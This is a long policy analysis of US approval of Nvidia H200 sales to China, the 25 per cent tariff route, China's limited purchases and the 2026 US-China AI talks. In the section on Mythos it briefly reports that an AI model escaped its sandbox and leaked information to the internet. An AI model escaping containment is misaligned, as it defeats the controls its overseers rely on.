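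Trump's explanation was confused. He said that Blackwell "just came out yesterday", though Nvidia had been selling it in large numbers for months. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025), he also recalled telling Xi that chip purchases were "really between you and NVIDIA", with the United States as a kind of referee. But any such sale needed a licence from the US government.

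Trump took a harder line after the meeting. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, he said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States" (The Washington Times, 2025). Within days, the White House had told federal agencies that Nvidia would get no licences for its scaled-down chip for China either, according to people cited by investingLive (2025).

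The Busan terms did not cover AI chips, so Trump could block or allow sales of Blackwell or any weaker chip to China without breaking the truce. In December he approved sales of the H200, which is less powerful than Blackwell.

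## The decision to sell the H200, December 2025 to January 2026

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social on 8 December 2025. He wrote that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He had told Xi, who "responded positively", according to DW. AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers would get the same terms. Fortune (2025) reported that the approval did not extend to Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

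The post followed weeks of discussion with advisers and a private meeting with Huang a few days earlier. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), which relies on one unnamed person familiar with the talks, describes options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything to try to overwhelm Huawei. Selling the H200 was a middle option, and officials estimated it would keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind American ones. According to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, some officials saw it as a compromise with Nvidia, which had wanted to sell a version of Blackwell.

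It is unclear what Washington got from Beijing in return. Lutnick had linked the H20 to magnets, but Trump mentioned no Chinese commitment in his post about the H200. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, the technology specialist Michael Horowitz called the decision a "unilateral concession". Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) later described the arrangement as "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but did not name anything that Beijing gave. Trump expected to meet Xi again in the spring, so he may have made the decision partly to build goodwill.

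### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, and BIS also named AMD's MI325X as a chip that qualifies.

These ceilings exclude Blackwell chips. According to the Institute for Progress' figures, the B300 performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. Trump had declined to approve the B30A, a Blackwell chip about half as powerful, for China. Even that chip would have a TPP of about 27,000.

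A chip under both ceilings gets case-by-case review in place of the presumption of denial, provided that the exporter meets a series of conditions:

- Exports of the chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of the same chip to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
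- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check each shipment there before it leaves, though it may test a sample instead of every chip.
- The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer may not give such users remote access to them.
- The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers and guards the site. If it rents out computing power, BIS must receive a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

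The volume cap also rules out any chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, because half of zero American sales is zero.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia applied to ship H200s straight from Taiwan to China, BIS would still presume denial. The same presumption applies to chips bound for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

BIS kept a good deal of discretion. In March 2026 officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). But by the autumn Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seems to have pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, case-by-case review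 was a weaker safeguard than the written rule suggests.

### How the government takes its 25 per cent

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, where customs collects a 25 per cent tariff on them and a laboratory tests them. Nvidia can then export them to China under its licence.

Trump signed the tariff on 14 January, the day before the new BIS export rule took effect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips the tariff covers. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, they are the only two chips subject to both the tariff and the export rule.

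The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and government use. It also rules out "drawback", a refund importers can often claim on goods they re-export. Without that clause, Nvidia might have got its money back once the chips left for China.

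At $30,000 a chip, a shipment of 10,000 H200s would be worth $300 million, and the tariff on it would be $75 million. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a think-tank memo, estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which equals the tariff on 900,000 chips at that price. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, so the tariff on that quarter's sales was probably no more than $600 million.

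### Does the detour make the charge legal?

The new design addresses each of the main objections to the 15 per cent arrangement: that Congress had not authorised it, that it violated the Export Clause, and that it violated the ban on licence fees.

Congress has authorised duties on imports through Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power covers licence fees on imports. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies gave Trump no power to set tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232. Nvidia pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States, so on its face it is not a tax on exports. The BIS rule does not mention the 25 per cent, so the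 government can say it charges nothing for an export licence.

Serious doubts remain about the tariff's legality. The Commerce Department justified it by finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but the exemptions cover nearly every chip that Americans would use. In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case interprets the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. Those chips enter the country mainly because BIS requires them to be tested there. The Congressional Research Service says a court might see this arrangement as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows the reverse. The timing also weakens the government's case, because Trump announced the 25 per cent two weeks before he received the Commerce report on which the tariff rests. The department had apparently still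 not published that report in late March.

Routing the chips through the United States also strengthens one of the objections it was meant to avoid. Unlike the H20s, the H200s are shipped to China from an American state, so the Export Clause applies more clearly to them. Dong points out that the Supreme Court looks at what a tax does in practice, whatever its label, and this one falls on chips because they are on their way to China. The government could reply that the tariff is not on exporting, since an H200 made in the United States and sold to China would escape it. But no H200s are made in the United States, which weakens that reply.

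The government's two main defences are hard to maintain together. To avoid the ban on licence fees, it has to argue that the tariff is ordinary import policy, unrelated to export licences. But the tariff applies to hardly any imports except the chips that BIS has routed through the United States on their way to China. The tariff is still easier to defend legally than the earlier 15 per cent charge, because it is based on a statute that allows duties and the government has published its terms.

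A lawsuit would also be easier to bring than in 2025. Plaintiffs could now challenge an actual duty, and competitors can more plausibly argue that the licences depended on the payment, because Trump announced both in the same post. But the only case the Congressional Research Service had reported by March was in a Delaware state court, where two Nvidia shareholders asked to see company records but did not ask the court to strike down the arrangement.

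### The case for selling

AI developers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software most of them use to run calculations on its chips. A laboratory that has written its code for CUDA has to rework and retest much of it before moving to Huawei's chips. Supporters of the sales want to keep Chinese developers from making that move. While Alibaba's engineers train models on H200s, they are not finding and fixing faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei has less revenue to spend on its next chip.

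David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, said one reason to sell China "lagging" chips was that "you can take market share away from Huawei", Transport Topics reported. *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that White House officials hoped to keep Chinese companies "hooked" on American technology.

In an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He had estimated that market at $50 billion for 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the H200 might earn $10 billion a year there if Beijing accepted it. Revenue on that scale would help pay for Nvidia's research.

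The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, also pointed to a precedent. He argued that for decades Washington had controlled technology exports on a "sliding scale", which preserved the American lead in the most advanced technology without pushing other countries to build replacements. He thought the strict controls on AI chips had produced a bad compromise, in which Huawei could still build systems able to train language models, though inefficiently, while Nvidia lost sales and everyone in China had a reason to stop depending on it.

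ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a think tank that favoured the sales, argues that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted, a home market without Nvidia. Its evidence is that the Chinese government told its companies in September 2025 not to buy Nvidia's products, after Washington had allowed the H20 again in August. This is a fair point against the ban, but it also weakens the case for expecting much from lifting it, because a government that could keep out the H20 could keep out the H200 too. Sacks himself said on 12 December, four days after the announcement, "They're rejecting our chips", and thought that Beijing had worked out the American strategy.

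Officials also believed that refusing to sell the H200 would deny China very little. Bloomberg reported that they judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. But the Huawei system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, so Huawei needed more than five chips to match each Blackwell. The comparison is good evidence that Huawei can build a powerful system, but much weaker evidence of how many it can build.

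### The case against

Opponents of the sale begin with China's shortage of advanced chips. According to Chris McGuire, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both publicly described this shortage as the main constraint on Chinese AI. McGuire argues that China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Chinese commentators have also acknowledged the shortage. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of China's debate over buying the H200, cites a report in the newspaper Securities Times that chips like the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training work.

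The H200 would help a lot with that shortage. Its total processing performance (TPP) is far higher than that of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy before. It also has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip at the time, and Huawei did not plan to match it before the last quarter of 2027, according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as the leading American ones for about 50 per cent more money, and the Chinese government would probably cover part of the extra cost.

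The H200 sales seemed unlikely to slow Huawei, because the evidence suggests that it was short of parts rather than customers. Huawei could sell every chip it made even if Chinese companies also bought H200s, so the H200s would add to China's total. Chinese factories could make only limited numbers of advanced processors and limited amounts of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. The Institute for Progress expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Beijing could also order companies to buy from Huawei. Under official pressure, DeepSeek had already used Huawei's chips despite owning Nvidia ones, and it failed to complete a training run as a result.

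American AI executives worried that Chinese cloud companies would use H200s to undercut them around the world. White House officials answered that the number of chips would be too low to matter, Albergotti reported. That answer conflicted with the administration's reasons for allowing the sales, since so few chips would hardly keep China's developers tied to Nvidia or take much business from Huawei.

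Many critics thought BIS could not enforce its conditions. The most likely customers were big cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. McGuire writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that BIS would have few means of proving that a buyer had broken its promises. IAPS points out that an H200 cannot be switched off remotely, and that a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips has less to fear from losing the next order. Keeping the chips away from companies with open military ties might not be enough. CNAS cites research showing that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

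The promise not to hurt American supply looked just as difficult to keep. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold all its output through 2026. McGuire concludes that BIS would have to block most or all exports to apply the rule faithfully, and that applying it loosely would address none of the original security concerns. Reuters reported that the US government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which suggests that it applied the rule fairly loosely.

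### What the sales could do to the compute gap

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed in December that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter far less than several million. It cited the Institute for Progress, which expected China to buy more than 2 million chips over the following year if there were no limit. The January rule set a lower ceiling, which CNAS estimated from published sales data. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and CNAS assumed that 85 per cent of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. The rule would allow China half that number, or 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the allowance to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined processing power of that many H200s.

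To see what 850,000 H200s would mean for China, one has to compare them with what China makes itself:

H200s' share of new capacity = H200s ÷ (H200s + Chinese output in H200-equivalents)

CNAS estimates China's AI chip output in 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of the stronger 910D. If China bought its full allowance of 850,000 H200s, they would make up 69 per cent of the computing power it added that year, and the total would be more than three times what domestic chips alone would provide.

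The result depends heavily on the forecast for Huawei. Bloomberg reported that Trump's officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, though in June 2025 the US estimate for 2025 had been only 200,000. The table uses 3 million and counts each 910C as 0.76 of an H200.

| Forecast of Chinese output in 2026 | H200-equivalents | Increase from 850,000 H200s | H200s' share of new capacity |
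|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 227,000 | 374% | 79% |
| CNAS average | 390,000 | 218% | 69% |
| Bloomberg | 555,000 | 153% | 60% |
| US officials | 2.27 million | 37% | 27% |

The H200 would add usefully but modestly to China's chip supply if the officials' forecast is right, which makes their decision look reasonable, but it would transform that supply under the other forecasts. Those lower forecasts are more plausible, because the officials' figure became public through one anonymous source and implies that Huawei's output would grow more than tenfold in a year despite the memory shortage. All four rows assume that China takes the full allowance within a year, but Beijing did not let its companies do so.

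McGuire, whose result is similar to that of CNAS, estimates that a cap of about 1 million H200s would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent. IAPS describes 900,000 H200-equivalents as about two years of Chinese production.

The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China if it exported no chips and nobody smuggled any. The lower figure uses Blackwell's speed at 8 bits and the higher one its speed at 4 bits, which few developers could yet use fully. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. That range allows for some smuggled Blackwells, up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and, in some scenarios, manufacturers switching capacity from Blackwells to H200s.

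The institute published these figures before BIS set its cap, but combining them with CNAS's numbers gives a rough estimate of the American lead under capped sales. If 850,000 H200s multiplied China's new computing power by 3.2 and American production stayed the same, a 21-fold lead would shrink to about 7-fold and a 49-fold lead to about 15-fold. CNAS, which opposed the sales, acknowledges that the lead would widen again if American computing power kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed.

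Exports might grow, because the same formula could apply to later chips. McGuire calculates that China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, a top Blackwell product, in 2027 if it were allowed half as many as American customers had bought. That would raise the computing power China added that year by more than 1,000 per cent.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes instead that Washington allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercially relevant quantities, and limit how many are sold. American companies could then compete with Huawei, but China would not automatically gain from each new generation of American chips. The ceiling in December 2025, based on the Ascend 910C, would have been a TPP of about 12,000, too low for the H200.

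## Why Beijing held back from buying the permitted chips

American licences did not guarantee sales, because Chinese companies also needed their own government's consent to buy. Beijing had already shown with the H20 that it might withhold consent. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Washington for exported chips to include tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which would let outsiders secretly access or control them.

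Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and in September told them not to buy Nvidia's products. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that large H20 orders had never come. She blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

If Beijing had traded magnets for the H20, as Lutnick claimed, it is odd that it warned companies off the chip within weeks. Perhaps it cared little about the H20 itself and wanted Washington to drop the control as a precedent for stronger chips. It may also have simply changed its mind.

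### Ten buyers and few deliveries

Beijing at first seemed more willing to take the H200. In January 2026 it agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By mid-May the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, or about 750,000 in all. But Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any because the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

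Beijing loosened its position slightly over the summer. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s.

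Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. The same article puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per buyer, so Washington may have raised it since May. According to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, companies could also use the chips in Hong Kong, but the city had too few data centres for large numbers of them, and its power supply was a concern.

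By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

Later that month Reuters reported Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion for licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. The table converts between dollars and chips at a rough price of $30,000 per chip.

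| 2026 | Value | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by mid-May | none | none |
| Sold in the quarter to 26 July | under $890 million | under 30,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | about 80,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, early November | about $18 billion | about 600,000 |

The H200s made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

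These figures are consistent with the May report that nothing had arrived. They are harder to reconcile with Stan's claim on 19 September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed H200s. Her evidence on deliveries was a US official's statement from July that very few had shipped, which was out of date by September. She was right that the general block remained, but Beijing was making exceptions for particular companies, and most of the licensed sales came in the quarter in which she was writing. In its August forecast for that quarter, Nvidia had assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres.

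Sales of 80,000 chips would give eight companies 10,000 each, close to what Reuters described. Nvidia cannot have sold most of the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, because it had sold at most about 110,000 H200s under the licences by 25 October and its forecast for the following quarter included no further sales. It probably still owned them. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers.

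Even the $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. China had once provided 13 per cent of the company's revenue.

### Companies want the chips, officials want independence

Chinese companies had plenty of reasons to buy. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, over $800,000, for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan.

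ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, more than fourteen times the licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. Beijing could block delivery of these cards too, but the companies probably would not have ordered them if they preferred Chinese chips.

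In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published in May, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the disagreement within the government. "Development boosters" want Chinese AI companies to have the computing power they need now. "Security hawks" will accept American chips only as a stopgap while China builds its own. Lee wrote that the volume of shipments and the uses Beijing allowed would show which camp was gaining influence.

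By that test the hawks were still ahead in November. The boosters had won an exception for training, where foreign chips are hardest to replace with Chinese ones. Faults in the hardware or its software can ruin a long training run, and DeepSeek had already failed to complete one on Huawei's chips. A finished model can run on much smaller groups of chips, so reserving this work, called inference, for domestic processors gives Chinese chipmakers a large market that they can more easily serve.

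### Testing the explanations

Beijing's support for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers explains most of what it did, including why it treated training and inference differently and why it wanted chips kept off the mainland. It also fits Beijing's decision to have the NDRC, an economic planner, rule on each purchase. Lutnick gave the same explanation to a Senate hearing in April, as did Treasury Secretary Bessent in November, when he spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

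If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, however, turning away an H200 gives Huawei no extra sale today and leaves a Chinese company with less computing power. The Hong Kong stockpile alone equals about a year and a half of China's AI chip output, which CNAS estimates at 390,000 H200-equivalents for 2026. The benefits to Beijing are mostly in the future. More developers will be used to Huawei's software, and Chinese chipmakers can invest in new factories knowing that Nvidia will not take their customers when the parts shortage ends.

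Fear that Washington would later cut off supplies is harder to isolate as a motive. By itself, it is a reason to buy quickly and stockpile, since chips already delivered would keep working after a cutoff. It favours restraint only if the government worries more about companies building their software around the chips. If ByteDance wrote its training software for H200s and Washington stopped sales a year later, ByteDance would keep its existing machines but would have to switch to Huawei to expand, without the year of experience it could have gained on Huawei's chips.

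There is some evidence that Beijing thought along these lines. One of Reuters' sources said in May that two regulations on supply-chain security from the State Council, China's cabinet, had set off a search across government for foreign dependencies in critical technology. Another said that changes on the American side had helped turn Beijing against the purchases, but did not make clear what had changed. Washington had also banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months in 2025. Beijing therefore likely had this fear, but it seems to have strengthened the case for domestic chips more than it drove policy on its own.

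Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS suggested in the DigiChina forum that the deal might be politically hard for Beijing to accept because buying more H200s would deepen China's reliance on Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. There is no sign that this concern decided any particular purchase.

Beijing's suspicion of hidden features in the chips was probably sincere too. The suspicion revived in 2026 because the United States required H200s to pass through its territory for testing, which gave Americans a chance to tamper with the chips. Reuters' sources described this detour mainly as a legal workaround. But a government convinced that the chips could spy on their owners would not have let ByteDance and Tencent install 10,000 each, or told companies they could use the rest in Hong Kong. The suspicion could justify keeping H200s out of government and military systems, though it does not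 explain why Beijing allowed them for training and discouraged them for inference, which uses the same hardware.

China may also have been holding out for Blackwell, and the black-market price of Blackwell servers shows that companies would have welcomed them. But there is little evidence that China was using its refusal to bargain. Stan reports that the US trade representative said chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit in May, where China would have had every reason to raise them if it was refusing the H200 to get Blackwell. Bessent said in November that Trump had taken a "very firm line" in keeping the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy, so someone may have been asking for more, but that could as easily have been Nvidia, which had lobbied for Blackwell sales a year earlier. Blackwell would also have threatened Huawei more than the H200 did, so a government that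 rationed the H200 to protect Huawei would probably have rationed Blackwell too.

### A concession Beijing did not much want

Chinese companies had bought at most about 15 per cent of the H200s that American licences allowed them. Trump had presented the permission as good news for Xi, but Xi had little reason to give much in return for chips that his own officials were keeping out. The permission still had some value to Beijing, which could let in more chips whenever the shortage of computing power became too severe, as it did on a small scale that summer. But Washington had granted this option without any publicly known concession from Beijing, which did not have to give anything up to keep it.

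The same problem weakens the threat to withdraw permission. Stopping H200 sales would hurt ByteDance and Alibaba, but it would also help the security hawks by proving that American supply was unreliable. Trump could have made the offer more attractive by convincing Beijing that sales would continue for years. That was difficult after the H20, and Nvidia made it harder by halting shipments in November.

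The concession also had a drawback for the United States. The H200 competes with Blackwell for TSMC's scarce capacity, so the 600,000 chips sitting unused in Hong Kong in early November had probably displaced others that American customers were waiting for.

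## AI on the leaders' agenda: Beijing in May and Washington in September 2026

Trump's first bargains with Beijing covered magnets, soybeans, tariffs and chips. The two governments had held only one round of talks on the dangers of AI, in Geneva in 2024. Xi suggested in Busan that they might cooperate on AI, but the truce did not include this. The dangers of AI reached the leaders' agenda in 2026, after an American company built a model so good at finding ways into computers that the company declined to put it on general sale.

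### Mythos and two different fears

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and said it would not release it to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software errors that let intruders in. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, it had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used free library for handling audio and video. It had also escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic said that some of these abilities had come from general improvements rather than deliberate training, which suggested that other companies' models would acquire them too.

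Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared a limited version of Mythos with a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own systems first. The group had no Chinese members, and analysts in China at the consultancy IDC, whose commentary ChinaTalk translated, thought this put the country in danger. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices rely heavily on open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. If a bank in New York and a bank in Shanghai run the same faulty program, the New York bank may hear about the flaw early through Glasswing and repair it. The Shanghai bank has to find the flaw itself or wait until the repair becomes public, and attackers who know about the flaw can break in before then.

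A Chinese think-tank representative asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic immediately refused, according to a New York Times report cited in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* (2026). The request alarmed the US National Security Council. Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, said that by August Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use.

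American officials were also afraid, but of criminals and terrorists. Lawder reported for Reuters during the May summit that they had warned these groups could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed their vulnerabilities, and planned to move on to regional and community banks. This may be why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already ran the trade talks with China, also came to speak for the administration on AI risk.

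Both governments would suffer if a criminal gang got hold of a model like Mythos, so they had a common interest in preventing it. But Beijing also feared what the United States might do with the model, and an agreement about criminals would not reduce that fear.

### Beijing: an agreement missing from both official lists

A week before the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, the outside specialists MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that Mythos made it time for government talks on reducing AI risk. They asked only for groundwork towards a common understanding, not negotiations over specific outcomes. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, when asked before the summit about reports of a planned AI dialogue, said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for Trump's visit, according to Fudan University in Shanghai.

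It is surprisingly hard to establish from the official record what the two leaders then agreed. These are the main statements in order.

| Date | Statement | What it covered on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent, television interview | A "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| 15 May | Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing | Nothing |
| 17 May | White House fact sheet | Nothing |
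| 19 May | Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between the governments |
| 30 May | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The two sides agreed to keep talking about guardrails |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives specifics on trade: 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and a Chinese promise to address American shortages of four named minerals. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names eight areas in which the leaders wanted more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but does not include AI among them.

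Answering a journalist's question on 19 May, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Hegseth, who had attended the Beijing meetings, told The Daily Signal (2026) at the end of the month that Washington wanted guardrails but also wanted "to maintain an advantage", which he called a "competing tension".

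Within weeks, officials of both governments had described the agreement to talk, so it is well attested, but neither government had published a date, an agenda or the name of anyone in charge. The evidence for the protocol is Bessent's word, and he described something different from Guo. Guo spoke of the two countries promoting AI and improving its governance together. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world", which may leave little for the two sides to negotiate. He also thought there would be no AI discussions with China if China were ahead.

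AI chip sales were handled separately from the leaders' talks. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that he knew nothing about the new H200 approvals for Chinese buyers and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

Semafor found that opinion in Washington was divided, though not neatly by party. Some people saw value in a channel but distrusted China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the agreement to talk a significant outcome that had received too little attention. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals of any kind and expected later meetings to manage tensions rather than resolve them. By the end of May there was no more than a promise to meet, so Heritage's count looks too low only if that promise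 counts as a deal.

### Four months of preparation

The talks took until September to arrange. In July Reuters reported that they would take place before Xi's visit to Washington and that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected very little from a first meeting. He thought the two sides might agree on some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

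Former US officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say as little as possible. US negotiators have the same reason to hold back, since Beijing could use the talks to learn about US AI.

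Suspicion grew over the summer. In June the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident that the Washington Examiner linked to China. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on AI developers that stole intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply, and officials in Beijing drew up options that included putting American AI companies on a restricted list, The Next Web reported. Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries.

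The choice of officials also limited what the talks could settle. Bessent's department oversees banks and imposes financial sanctions. Commerce licenses the chips, the Pentagon deals with military uses, and the White House science office under Michael Kratsios handles technology policy. Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. China's Foreign Ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke for it at a United Nations meeting in Xi'an in August (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (2026)), but he is a diplomat. Neither government had put forward a body with both the technical knowledge to judge what an AI model had done and the authority over security agencies to act on that judgement. Trade negotiators can agree that two countries should warn each other about dangerous incidents, but other officials would have to work out which incidents are dangerous.

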